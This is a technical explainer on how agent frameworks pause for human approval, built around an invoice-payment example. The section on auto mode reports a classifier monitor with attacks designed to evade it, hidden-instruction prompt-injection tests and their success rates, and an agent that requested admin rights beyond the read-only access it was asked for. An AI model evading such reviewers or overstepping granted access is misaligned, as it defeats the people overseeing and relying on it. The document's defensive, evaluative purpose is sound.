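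Genkit also recommends `respond` for some approvals, which seems to contradict LangChain's advice because Genkit's example involves a different kind of tool. The pending call is to `userApproval`, which only asks for a yes or no, so "approved: false" is a correct result. But if the model doesn't call `userApproval`, it can still send the money unless the payment tool also checks for approval.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, likewise attaches the rule to the tool, with a setting called `needsApproval`. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lists two possible answers, approve and reject. More unusually, a host application can make an answer apply to every later call to the same tool in that run by adding `alwaysApprove` or `alwaysReject`, according to OpenAI's *human in the loop*. The SDK saves this choice with the paused run, so it still applies when the run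 resumes days later. A clerk who picks "always approve" for a $24 courier bill would also approve the $4,200 payment that the agent proposes with the same tool ten minutes later.

One approval can also cover several actions. If the agent operates a computer through its screen, the model may propose a group of actions, such as a mouse movement followed by a click, and the SDK can present the group for a single approval.

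OpenAI describes the approving party as "a person or policy", and its sample code approves each pending action in a loop without asking anyone. A LangChain sample for streaming does the same. Both are demonstrations, but the code would also run in a real product. The framework cannot detect whether an approval came from a person or from code.

### Who writes the policy?

With LangChain's middleware, the developer chooses which tools wait for a person, under what conditions, and which answers are permitted. The developer may also write the description that the person reads. One of LangChain's examples permits only `approve` for a "critical operation", so the person can agree or leave the question unanswered, but cannot refuse. Helper agents can have their own policies that override the main agent's, so the same payment tool might wait for a person in one part of the product and not in another.

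The policy does not establish who is answering. In an example for LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the description for deleting records includes "Requires manager approval", but the returned decision has no field for the manager's identity. The host application therefore has to check that the person approving the deletion is a manager.

In finished products, more people help determine which actions wait for approval. Anthropic says that the maker of an MCP tool can mark it as requiring user interaction, and that no permission mode in Claude Code will then approve it automatically. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the labels attached to outside tools also affect what needs approval.

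A company can set the mode in which its employees' Claude Code sessions start, but employees can switch to another mode unless the company removes it. Rules that deny an action or require asking the user first apply in every mode, even `bypassPermissions`, which otherwise skips nearly all checks. A project's settings file can't turn that mode on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't switch off the checks on the user's machine.

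Users also write policy, often without realizing it, because each "don't ask again" becomes a rule. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a program such as Python. The second rule is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. At some point, 62% of users had either used `bypassPermissions` or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

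A developer may design a careful set of questions and find that half the users have answered most of them in advance. *Human in the Loop*, a guide for Amazon's Strands Agents framework, describes an approval handler that allows for this by asking a person only when a tool is not already allowed or trusted.

### Letting a model decide

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, partly on the grounds that people rarely refuse permission prompts.

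A classifier can distinguish between actions that use the same kind of command, which a list of tool names can't do. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Granting either level of access would have used the same kind of command. The classifier compared the role with what the person had asked for and blocked the assignment.

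Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which hands approval requests to a separate agent. It reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the boundary does not change. OpenAI says it does not leave the decision to the main agent because that agent is trying to finish the task, and so has an incentive to treat an approval as an obstacle.

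Both products limit how long an agent can keep trying after its actions are blocked. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

They also limit how far the user can overrule the reviewer. In Codex, a user can select a denied action and approve one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can refuse it if the policy forbids that kind of action. An enterprise's policy takes precedence over the user's own. Claude Code has a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the classifier should never approve. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command personally. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can tell the classifier which code repositories and domains it trusts,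 which influences the classifier's decisions before any user sees them.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the screening catches most dangerous commands but not all. In one experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety problems, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

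In another test, which Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried to take control of an agent through instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without a classifier. The results for Codex show more clearly how much a reviewer can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded under full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

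For the accounts department, mistakes that don't look dangerous are harder to catch, such as a wrong amount in a payment the clerk requested to Northfield Paper, a real supplier. A reviewing model might compare the amount with the invoice if it has access to the invoice, but these models mainly look for destructive actions, leaks and attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company that wants someone to check the amount on each large payment would need to write an explicit rule for it. In Claude Code, a rule that always asks still prompts the user in auto mode.

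## How does AG-UI carry the question to the screen and the answer back?

LangGraph passes a question to the code that called the agent. If that code runs on a server and the clerk is using a browser, the question still has to reach the browser, and AG-UI defines the messages for this. The host application starts each run with one request. The agent replies with a stream of events, which are small typed messages reporting, for example, that a tool call has begun or more text has arrived. According to AG-UI's *Run Input*, that request is the only message the application sends to the agent, so the clerk's answer can't be sent into a run that is already under way.

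An agent that needs an answer therefore ends its run. The last event contains the questions, and the application sends the answers in the request that starts the next run on the same thread. AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a pre-release draft of the 1.0 rules, treats the interrupted run as closed, so only an error may follow, for instance if the connection fails while the last events are being sent. The application must then treat the run as failed, even if the question is already on the clerk's screen.

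This means no connection has to stay open over the weekend. But every request has to include the conversation so far, because AG-UI gives the agent no other way to learn about earlier turns, so even the request sent by clicking "Approve" may include a hundred old messages.

### The Northfield invoice in two messages

On Friday the agent first streams the proposed payment. One event names the tool and gives the call an ID, `call-52`, others carry the arguments, and another marks them as complete. The run then ends with this event:

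```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "northfield-1182",
  "runId": "run-1",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [{
      "id": "int-7f3a",
      "reason": "tool_call",
      "message": "Pay this invoice?",
      "toolCallId": "call-52",
      "responseSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "approved": { "type": "boolean" },
          "editedArgs": { "type": "object" }
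        },
        "required": ["approved"]
      },
      "expiresAt": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z"
    }]
  }
}
```

On Monday the clerk corrects the amount and confirms. The application starts a new run with a request that includes the following, along with the message history and the state:

```json
{
  "threadId": "northfield-1182",
  "runId": "run-2",
  "resume": [{
    "interruptId": "int-7f3a",
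    "status": "resolved",
    "payload": {
      "approved": true,
      "editedArgs": {
        "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
        "invoice": "INV-1182",
        "amount_usd": 2400
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Like an `edit` in LangChain's middleware, `editedArgs` replaces all the arguments, so the request repeats the supplier and the invoice number. The agent pays $2,400 and reports the result under `call-52`, the ID of Friday's call, without announcing the call a second time. The payment leaves a record in three places:

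| Part of the record | Where it is | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` events in `run-1` | $4,200 |
| Decision | `resume` list in the request for `run-2` | $2,400 |
| Result | `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` event in `run-2` | $2,400 |

The decision is in the application's request, while the proposal and the payment are in the agent's events. A company that logs only the events will find a proposal for $4,200 and a payment of $2,400, with nothing to explain the change. AG-UI lets the agent repeat the request in the event that opens the new run, but doesn't require it. The clerk's name isn't in the record either. An answer can include extra data, such as a signature to prove that nobody tampered with the decision, but AG-UI leaves the format of that data to the application and the agent.

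The names `approved` and `editedArgs` follow a pattern recommended in AG-UI's guide to interrupts. Agents can specify other names, and LangChain's middleware uses `type` and `edited_action`. So either the application follows the schema in each question, or the answer is converted by the bridge, which is the code that translates between a framework and AG-UI.

### The fields of an interrupt

Only `id` and `reason` are mandatory.

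| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id` | The identifier that the answer must repeat |
| `reason` | The kind of question |
| `message` | Text for the person who answers |
| `toolCallId` | The tool call that needs a decision |
| `responseSchema` | The expected form of the answer |
| `expiresAt` | The deadline for an answer |
| `metadata` | Extra data, such as LangGraph's checkpoint ID |
| `subagentRunId` | The subagent that asked, if it wasn't the main agent |

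In the example, the interrupt doesn't contain the amount, so to show the clerk $4,200, the application has to keep the earlier events and look up `call-52` in them. A payment screen should take its figures from the call rather than from `message`, which is free text from the agent's side. If the text read "Pay Northfield Paper $2,400?" while the call was for $4,200, a clerk who saw only the text would approve a $4,200 payment believing it was $2,400.

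The guide defines three standard reasons. `tool_call` is for approving a tool call, `input_required` for missing information, and `confirmation` for a yes-or-no question that isn't tied to a tool. Frameworks can add their own, such as `langgraph:database_modification`. An application that doesn't recognise a reason must still show the question, using the message, the schema and the metadata, because the same agent may be used through a web page, a terminal or Slack, and few of these will have a special screen for every question. CopilotKit's *Headless Interrupts* describes how to show the question outside a chat, in a dashboard, a side panel or a pop-up window.

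The response schema also determines whether the application may offer editing. If `editedArgs` is missing from the schema, the clerk should see only the choice to approve or refuse. AG-UI passes the schema along without checking the answer against it. According to the guide, applications should check the answer before sending it, and agents may check it when it arrives.

### Refusing and walking away

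Each entry in the resume list has a status. `resolved` means the user answered, even if the answer was a refusal, which the application sends as `"approved": false` in the payload. `cancelled` means the user left the question unanswered, perhaps by closing the window. This status is different from the "cancelled" outcome of a whole run.

In the guide's example of an abandoned question, the agent doesn't run the tool call. But under the draft, the agent's developer decides what an abandoned question means. An abandoned question normally has no payload, so code that stops a payment only when it finds `"approved": false` could pay $4,200 after the clerk closes the window without answering. It is safer to pay only when the status is `resolved` and `approved` is true.

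### Rules for the next run

**Every open question needs an entry.** Suppose the agent has asked about three payments at once: Northfield's, a duplicate invoice and a courier's bill. In LangChain's per-call mode, each payment can go out as soon as the clerk has answered for it. AG-UI doesn't support partial answers, so no payment can go out until the clerk has dealt with all three. CopilotKit's *Pausing the Agent for Input* and TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing* both describe client libraries that store each answer and resume the run when the set is complete.

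An early AG-UI proposal, CopilotKit's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle*, allowed only one interrupt per run. The later list format suits parallel payments but works poorly when different people have to answer. If a manager has to answer the question about the courier's bill, the clerk's two answers wait until the manager responds. The application could mark the third question as abandoned so that the other two answers can go through, provided the developer has programmed the agent to ask it again.

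**Open questions block other input.** The guide requires any request on a paused thread to include answers to the open questions. This prevents the LangGraph mistake described earlier, where a typed chat message starts new work instead of answering the question. TanStack's client blocks ordinary input during a pause to prevent a second branch of the conversation.

It also means the clerk can't ask the agent about a suspicious invoice, for example "Does this total include the discount?", before deciding. To allow such questions, the host application could send them on a separate thread with a copy of the invoice, or the developer could add an "ask first" option to the response schema.

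**Questions can expire.** In the example, the deadline is Tuesday at 5 p.m. After that, the application may no longer send an approval. Under the draft, it must mark the question as abandoned before the thread can continue.

A developer can easily disable the deadline by accident, because AG-UI accepts any text in `expiresAt`. By convention the field holds a standard date and time, and AG-UI's reference implementation reads it as a date. If the developer writes "end of Tuesday", the question will appear never to expire.

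**Repeating an answer must be safe.** If the office network fails just after the clerk presses "Confirm", the application can't tell whether the answer arrived, so it sends the answer again. According to the guide, a repeated answer with the same thread, interrupt ID, status and payload must do no harm. AG-UI doesn't provide this protection, so the agent has to record which answers it has already acted on, or give the bank an idempotency key.

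The draft requires an interrupt's ID to be unique only within its run. If an agent calls the first question in every run `int-1`, two payment approvals on one thread can contain the same values (`int-1`, `resolved` and `"approved": true`). An agent that filters out repeats by comparing only those values and the thread ID would then discard the second approval. Giving every question a random ID avoids this.

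### Which rules apply in version 1.0

AG-UI's guide and its specification don't agree on everything, and the guide still contained its older rules after version 1.0 came out. AG-UI's *Key Changes* gives the specification authority over behaviour, so software for version 1.0 should follow the specification where the two conflict. They differ on these points:

| Situation | Guide | Draft of the 1.0 specification |
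|---|---|---|
| An answer names an unknown interrupt | The run fails | The agent should ignore that answer, continue and give a warning |
| The list leaves out an open question | The run fails | The request fails before a run starts |
| An approval arrives after the deadline | The run fails | The request fails, but the application can still abandon the question |
| The application sends an answer twice | Repeating it must be safe | No rule in the section on interrupts |

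The third row resolves a conflict between two rules in the guide. Under the guide, an application can't send a resume after the deadline, but it also can't send any other request on a thread with an open question. Read literally, these rules would leave the clerk unable to use the thread after Tuesday. The draft's rule on abandoning a question lets the application use the thread again.

The change in the first row is less lenient than it seems. If the application sends an answer to `int-7f3b` instead of `int-7f3a`, the request still fails because the real question has no answer. The change matters for surplus answers, for example if a clerk double-clicks "Confirm" and the second request arrives after the first has settled the payment and no question is open. Under the guide, the second run fails, and the clerk may see an error although the payment went through. Under the draft, the agent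 continues without the surplus answer, so the model may get another turn with nothing new to respond to. It might repeat its last message, or propose another payment and ask the clerk about it. Disabling the button after the first click would avoid both outcomes.

### Checkpoints and rebuilt runs

Just before an agent ends a run with a question, the guide requires it to send full copies of the messages and of any state it will need to resume. LangGraph keeps a checkpoint on its server, but some frameworks keep nothing between runs. The copies let the application return the messages and state to those frameworks on Monday.

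LangGraph resumes from its own checkpoint, but a server using TanStack's AI library can resume without storage. The browser sends back the whole message history, and the server finds the unanswered payment call in it, checks that the answers cover every open question, and continues with the call.

The application sends the same kind of request in both cases and gets the result under `call-52`. AG-UI requires the two methods to look identical from outside and treats checkpoints as an internal optimisation. In principle, the company could replace LangGraph with TanStack's library and keep the clerk's approval screen.

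The two methods differ in how far the server can trust the request. According to TanStack's *Migration*, the version without storage has no protection against repeated answers, because the server rebuilds the questions from data the client supplies. I think the same weakness affects the pending payment. Someone who controls the browser could send back a history in which the agent had proposed $42,000, and the server would have no original to compare it with, so a rule that lets the clerk approve or refuse but not edit would offer little protection. A server with its own checkpoint can use its saved copy of the call instead of the client's history.

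AG-UI's guidance is to keep secrets out of an agent's state and messages, because both travel to the application in the browser and back. A bank password stored in either would end up on the clerk's computer, whereas LangGraph could have kept it in a checkpoint on the server.

The browser also has to keep the question. AG-UI's messages have no field for an open interrupt, so if an application saves only the conversation on Friday, it will still have the payment call on Monday but not the response schema or the deadline. assistant-ui's *Runtime options* tells developers to store the interrupts alongside the agent's message so that the question reappears when the page reloads.

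### Asking through a tool in the front end

An agent can also get an answer from a user without an interrupt. The application can list its own tools, called front-end tools, in the request that starts a run. One might open a form, and another might draw a chart. The agent can call these tools, but the application runs them.

Suppose the accounting product offers a tool called `ask_cost_centre`. The model calls it, and the agent ends the run because it can't produce the result itself. AG-UI's *Tool Calls* requires this run to end as a success. The final event can list the unanswered call under `pendingToolCallIds`. The application shows the clerk a form, and includes the answer in the next request as an ordinary message in the conversation:

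```json
{
  "id": "msg-19",
  "role": "tool",
  "toolCallId": "call-60",
  "content": "{\"cost_centre\": 7100}"
}
```

A run that leaves the clerk with a question is still labelled a "success" because the agent can't determine whether it is waiting for anything. If the tool draws a chart, the chart may be all the user wanted, and no further run is needed. Only the application has the information about what its tool does. A company that monitors its agents therefore can't conclude from a high share of successful runs that the agents finished their work, since some of those runs may be waiting for a clerk.

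The list of pending calls is also optional. If it is missing, the application has to search the run's events for calls that received no result. It must answer all of them before the thread can continue, even if the clerk declined, because many models reject a conversation that contains an unanswered call.

| | Interrupt | Front-end tool |
|---|---|---|
| How the run ends | Interrupted | Success |
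| Where the answer goes | The `resume` list | A tool message in the conversation |
| What runs the tool | Usually the agent's server | The host application |
| Deadline | Optional | None defined by AG-UI |

Which software can pause a payment depends on where the payment tool runs. If `pay_supplier` is a front-end tool, the application can ask the clerk before every payment, however the agent is written. AG-UI recommends that applications get consent before running tools with side effects, and forbids them to claim that the user approved a call when they did not. If `pay_supplier` runs on the agent's server, the server has to enforce the pause. Adding a front-end `confirm_payment` tool wouldn't be enough, because the model could skip it, as it can with Genkit's `userApproval`.

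Mixing up the two methods can produce a false record. When the clerk approves a payment that the server is supposed to make, a client library that handles the payment as a front-end tool might write "approved" into the conversation as the tool's result. The model would then treat the payment as complete, although no money had moved. To prevent this, AG-UI's .NET adapter marks such questions with `"ag-ui:tool-execution": "server"`, which means the application should send only the decision and leave the result to the server. A client can ignore the marker, so the server still has to reject made-up results from clients.

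TanStack seems to depart from AG-UI's rule that agents must not report a run as interrupted when it stops for a front-end tool. According to TanStack's *Migration*, version 1.0 of its AI library represents client-side tools as interrupts, along with approvals and general pauses. An application that expects a successful run with pending tool calls may therefore need separate code for TanStack.

### Support in agent frameworks

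A framework that works with AG-UI doesn't necessarily support its interrupts. CopilotKit counted 30 live AG-UI integrations when it released version 1.0, but the guide lists interrupt support for only two frameworks, LangGraph and Amazon's Strands Agents. That list is incomplete, since TanStack's library and the .NET adapter also handle approvals.

Strands passes on its interrupts in the new format. LangGraph's bridge accepts answers in the `resume` list, but by default it still sends questions in an older format, a custom event called `on_interrupt`. The developer has to turn on the new interrupt outcome with the `emitInterruptOutcome` setting (`emit_interrupt_outcome` in Python).

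LangGraph's default creates a problem for newer applications. AG-UI counts a run without an outcome as a success, so an application that checks only the outcome and ignores the custom event will treat Friday's run as complete. The clerk will never see the question, and Northfield won't be paid. The 1.0 draft forbids agents to report an interrupted run as a success, so the default appears to break that rule to support older applications.

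Those applications send answers through a general-purpose field, `forwardedProps.command`, which AG-UI passes to the agent unchanged and without interpreting it. AG-UI's rules on covering every question and respecting deadlines therefore don't apply, so the application or LangGraph has to do any checking.

Turning on the new outcome can break a working product, because older clients stop resuming runs once they receive it. Developers can avoid this by updating the application first. CopilotKit's library recognises both formats, so a product that uses it can then switch LangGraph over and turn off the old event last.

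An application can check in advance whether an agent declares support for interrupts and for approval with edits. However, the declaration is optional, so a missing entry doesn't mean that the agent lacks the capability, and AG-UI's basic HTTP client has no way to request the declaration. An application that has to work with several frameworks should therefore be ready to handle pending front-end calls and LangGraph's custom event as well as the new outcome.

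Upgrading can also make it impossible to answer questions that are already open. TanStack tells developers to upgrade the server and the client together, and to finish or drop any runs that paused under version 0.x, because 1.0 can't resume them. If the company upgraded on Saturday, the clerk would have to start the Northfield payment again on Monday.

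## Can a user edit the agent's working state?

If the clerk corrects the pending payment to $2,400, the agent's record of the invoice still contains $4,200. With AG-UI, the clerk can correct that record too, because the host application holds a copy of the agent's state and sends it back at the start of every run. But the correction doesn't reach the agent until the next run, and it affects the agent's work only if the developer has made the agent read it.

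### Snapshots and deltas

The agent keeps the application's copy up to date with two events. According to AG-UI's *State*, a `STATE_SNAPSHOT` replaces the whole copy without merging anything, and a `STATE_DELTA` carries a list of changes to it. Suppose the accounts agent is working on two invoices:

```json
{
  "invoices": [
    { "number": "INV-1182", "supplier": "Northfield Paper", "amount_due_usd": 4200 },
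    { "number": "C-0931", "supplier": "Harbor Couriers", "amount_due_usd": 310 }
  ]
}
```

If the agent rereads the Northfield invoice and finds its own mistake, it can correct the figure without sending everything again:

```json
{
  "type": "STATE_DELTA",
  "delta": [
    { "op": "replace", "path": "/invoices/0/amount_due_usd", "value": 2400 }
  ]
}
```

The path leads to the list of invoices, then to item 0, the first item, and then to the amount. This format is called JSON Patch. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) defines six operations: `add`, `remove`, `replace`, `move`, `copy` and `test`. The application carries out a patch's operations in order, each on the result of the one before. If any operation fails, the whole patch fails and the state stays unchanged.

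A patch works only if both sides start from the same value. At the start of a run, that value is the state in the application's request, or an empty object if the request has none. Each later snapshot or delta changes it. AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas* advises agents to send a snapshot whenever they can't guarantee that the two copies match, for instance after an error or at the start of a run on an old thread.

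The conversation has its own snapshot event, with less strict rules. A message in the snapshot replaces the application's message with the same ID and appears in the same place on the screen. The application removes most messages that aren't in the snapshot, so a note the application added during a run may disappear.

### When an edit reaches the agent

AG-UI's developer guide, *State Management*, describes shared state as a "bidirectional communication channel" that both sides can modify. Microsoft's *State Management with AG-UI* likewise describes "bidirectional sync". CopilotKit's product page, *Shared state between agent and user*, gives the example of a user dragging a slider and the agent receiving the change, with each side's edits streaming to the other as `STATE_DELTA` events.

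Under AG-UI's rules, those events travel only from the agent to the application. The user's edits go into the `state` field of the request that starts the next run. The draft of version 1.1 has the same rule, and AG-UI's list of changes since 1.0 doesn't mention state. In CopilotKit's developer documentation, *Shared State* also says that the agent reads the user's changes on its next run. assistant-ui's *Agent state* warns that its function for editing state is "not a live channel" into a run already in progress.

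So the state does travel both ways, but the agent's changes can appear on the screen within a run, while the clerk's changes wait for the next one. Suppose the clerk spots the wrong amount while the agent is still working:

| Time | What happens | Amount on screen | Amount in the agent's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The run starts | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| 10:00:20 | The clerk types 2,400 into the form | $2,400 | $4,200 |
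| 10:00:30 | The model proposes a payment of $4,200 | $2,400 | $4,200 |
| 10:00:31 | The agent sends a snapshot and asks for approval | $4,200 | $4,200 |

The snapshot in the last row, which is the copy of the state that an agent sends before it pauses, overwrites the clerk's correction. If the agent had sent no snapshot, the form would show $2,400 next to a payment request for $4,200. That might be worse, since the clerk could reasonably assume that the correction had reached the payment.

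assistant-ui avoids the problem in its example by disabling the edit button while the agent is running. The developer has to add this to each control. Without it, an edit goes into the same local copy that the agent's events are changing.

Once the run has ended, the clerk can edit safely because no more events are arriving. If the agent isn't waiting for an answer, the application can start a new run right after the edit. CopilotKit suggests adding a short message to the model describing the change. This helps because the application returns the whole state without listing what the user changed. The conversation may also still mention $4,200 several times, leaving the model with two amounts and no indication of which is current.

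If the agent has paused for approval, the edit has to travel with the answer. The clerk can refuse the payment and correct the invoice record in one request:

```json
{
  "threadId": "northfield-1182",
  "runId": "run-2",
  "state": {
    "invoices": [
      { "number": "INV-1182", "supplier": "Northfield Paper", "amount_due_usd": 2400 },
      { "number": "C-0931", "supplier": "Harbor Couriers", "amount_due_usd": 310 }
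    ]
  },
  "resume": [{
    "interruptId": "int-7f3a",
    "status": "resolved",
    "payload": { "approved": false }
  }]
}
```

The request must also include the message history, which is omitted here. The agent drops the $4,200 payment and can write a new one from the corrected record. An agent that resumes from its own checkpoint must first copy the returned state into that checkpoint, or it will continue with the old amount.

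### A patch on the wrong invoice

Editing during a run can cause worse problems than a lost correction. Suppose a colleague has already paid Northfield by hand, so the clerk deletes that invoice from the list on the screen. The agent is still running and can't detect the deletion, so it sends the patch shown earlier, which sets the amount of item 0 to $2,400.

| Moment | Agent's list | Clerk's list |
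|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | Northfield $4,200, Harbor $310 | Northfield $4,200, Harbor $310 |
| After the deletion | Northfield $4,200, Harbor $310 | Harbor $310 |
| After the patch | Northfield $2,400, Harbor $310 | Harbor **$2,400** |

Under Bryan and Nottingham's rules, removing an item from a list moves each later item up one place. Harbor Couriers is now item 0, so the application assigns Northfield's amount to the courier. The next run starts from the application's copy, so the agent may propose overpaying the courier by $2,090.

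If the agent sends a snapshot before the run ends, the courier's bill goes back to $310, but the Northfield invoice reappears. The agent may then pay an invoice that the colleague has already settled.

AG-UI has rules for patches that go wrong, but this patch doesn't count as one:

| Problem with the patch | What the application does |
|---|---|
| An operation lacks a required part, such as its path | Treats the run as failed |
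| An operation has an unknown name, such as `increment` | Drops that operation with a warning and applies the rest |
| The path doesn't exist, or a `test` fails | Discards the whole patch with a warning, and may continue with the old state |
| The path exists but now leads to another invoice | Applies the patch |

A `replace` operation only needs something to exist at its path, so with two invoices the patch succeeds. If Northfield had been the only invoice, item 0 would have been missing after the deletion and the patch would have failed harmlessly.

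AG-UI is also more lenient than JSON Patch because it drops unknown operations, which Bryan and Nottingham treat as errors. This lets older applications work with newer agents, but it could remove a safeguard. If a future operation checked that an invoice was still unpaid, an older application would skip the check and apply the change that followed it.

Even when a patch fails, the clerk and the agent may both be unaware of it. The client code in the AG-UI guide to state management writes the warning to the browser's developer console, where the clerk is unlikely to look, and leaves the screen unchanged. The guide says the application can ask for a fresh snapshot, but AG-UI has no message for requesting one during a run. The two copies of the state can stay different until the agent happens to send a snapshot or the next run begins.

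### Checking which invoice is at the path

The agent can protect its correction with a `test` operation, which compares a value in the application's copy with the one the agent expects:

```json
[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/invoices/0/number", "value": "INV-1182" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/invoices/0/amount_due_usd", "value": 2400 }
]
```

After the clerk's deletion, the number at item 0 is C-0931. The test fails, so the application discards both operations and the courier's bill stays at $310.

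The same method can protect an edit to the amount. Testing that the amount is still 4200 would stop the agent from overwriting a figure the clerk had just changed. The test also compares types, so the number 2400 doesn't equal the text "2400". Web forms often return numbers as text, and if an application stores them without converting them, the test could fail even though nobody had changed the amount.

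Alternatively, the developer can avoid positions altogether by storing each invoice under its number:

```json
{
  "invoices": {
    "INV-1182": { "supplier": "Northfield Paper", "amount_due_usd": 4200 },
    "C-0931": { "supplier": "Harbor Couriers", "amount_due_usd": 310 }
  }
}
```

The agent's correction now goes to `/invoices/INV-1182/amount_due_usd`. If the clerk has deleted that invoice, the path no longer exists and the patch fails. Deleting one invoice no longer changes the path to another. The order of named fields has no meaning in JSON, so the application needs a separate field, such as the due date, to sort the list.

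Stable names don't help if the agent sends the whole invoice again with `add`. Because `add` creates the entry if it is missing and replaces it if it exists, it would bring back the deleted invoice or overwrite the clerk's correction without an error.

Neither method specifies which change to keep when edits conflict. AG-UI's guide leaves that to developers, advising them to "implement strategies" for conflicts between the agent and the front end. Disabling editing during a run is probably enough for a payments screen. If runs last many minutes, the application could instead keep the clerk's edits in a separate draft, apply them by invoice number when the run ends, and ask the clerk about any field the agent has also changed.

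Software for writing documents together has dealt with this problem for years. *AI agents as CRDT peers* (Willis, 2026) describes a demonstration editor in which the agent joins a document as a participant, with its own cursor and streaming edits. The editor is built on Yjs, a collaborative editing library that uses a CRDT (conflict-free replicated data type), a data structure that lets people edit separate copies at the same time and merges the results. Yjs identifies items by more than their current position, so deleting one paragraph doesn't redirect an edit meant for another. This suits long texts that a user and an agent write together. But if they enter different amounts for the same invoice, a CRDT guarantees only that every copy ends up with the same amount, which may be the wrong one.

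### Making the agent use the edited state

The corrected record may still have no effect when it arrives with the next run, because AG-UI requires the agent to calculate its patches from that state but not to show the state to the model. Agents should, however, make everything in `context`, a separate field in the AG-UI request, available to the model.

In the recipe example in CrewAI's *Shared State*, the model uses the user's edits because the developer's code writes the whole state into the prompt. In CopilotKit's example, middleware adds the user's preferences to the prompt. If the developer deletes that step, the form still looks editable and the application still sends the data, but the user's edits no longer affect the model's output.

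Frameworks differ in how much of this they do for the developer. CopilotKit's built-in agent automatically adds the state to its prompt, but only when the state isn't empty, so CopilotKit advises developers to set a starting value that shows the model which fields exist. Pydantic says its agent library puts state from the front end only into an object that the developer has designed to receive it. CopilotKit also supports Agent Spec, but without shared state, and tells developers to use messages or tool calls instead.

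Ordinary code can read the state too, which is safer for exact figures. An example in AG-UI's guide puts a proposed email into the state, where the user can approve, reject or change it before the agent sends it. The accounts agent could handle payments the same way. The model would name the invoice to pay, and the payment code would take the amount from the shared record just before paying. Correcting the record would then correct the payment too, so the clerk wouldn't also have to edit the tool call's arguments.

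This arrangement makes the shared record much more sensitive, though, because anyone who can change the record can change the payment. A patch applied to the wrong invoice can also change the payment. The payment code would need to check the amount against the invoice or the figure the clerk approved.

Developers can also lose data when they write the editing control. In CopilotKit's library, `setState` replaces the whole state, and CrewAI warns that code which sends only the changed fields will drop the conversation and other data the agent needs. For the clerk's correction, the code has to copy the existing state and replace one amount:

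```javascript
agent.setState({
  ...agent.state,
  invoices: agent.state.invoices.map((invoice) =>
    invoice.number === "INV-1182"
      ? { ...invoice, amount_due_usd: 2400 }
      : invoice
  ),
});
```

If the code copies an older version of the state, such as one it saved when the clerk opened the form, it overwrites everything the agent has changed since. The assistant-ui function can avoid this by calculating the new state from the latest local copy.

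### Who may read and who may write

The clerk shouldn't be able to edit everything the agent holds, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit everything on the clerk's screen. CopilotKit's product page describes three arrangements, which a developer can combine in one product. In the accounting product, they might look like this:

| Data | Agent | Host application |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice records | Reads and writes | Reads and writes |
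| The invoice that the clerk has selected | Reads | Reads and writes |
| Progress through November's folder | Reads and writes | Reads |

The second row relies on AG-UI's `context` field. The application sends the selected invoice to the agent in this field, and AG-UI has no event that lets the agent change it.

The third row is harder to enforce. The agent's progress is part of the shared state, so the application sends it back with the next run. An ordinary clerk can't edit it if the screen offers no way to, but someone who controls the browser can, just as they can edit the message history. AG-UI's state is a single JSON value that doesn't mark which fields the user may change, so the agent's server has to compare the returned state with its own saved copy and reject changes to protected fields.

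On Cloudflare's platform for agents, developers can put this check in a function called `validateStateChange`. According to *Store and sync state*, the server stores the state and runs this function before accepting any change. In Cloudflare's example, players can join a game but only the server can change its status. The accounting product could use the same function to let the clerk correct an amount but not mark an invoice as paid. Developers can also make a connection read-only, for example for an auditor who only needs to watch.

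Cloudflare's agents also receive the user's edits sooner, because the *Client SDK* sends each edit at once over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. The agent then broadcasts the new state. The clerk's correction could reach the agent's stored state mid-task, but a model that has already received the prompt with $4,200 would still write $4,200, and the agent would pay that amount unless its code checks the state again first.

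Conflicts can also occur because each write replaces the whole value. If the clerk and the agent change different invoices at almost the same moment, each starting from the old list, the later write can erase the earlier change. If the developer adds a version number to the state, the validation function could prevent this by comparing versions.

### Previews of unfinished changes

Some agents show a change before they have made it. A model may need a minute to write a long plan, and by default the screen may not change until it finishes. Microsoft's agent framework can show the text as the model writes it, which Microsoft calls predictive state updates. The developer links a field in the state to an argument of a tool:

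```python
predict_state_config = {
    "invoices": {"tool": "update_invoices", "tool_argument": "invoices"},
}
```

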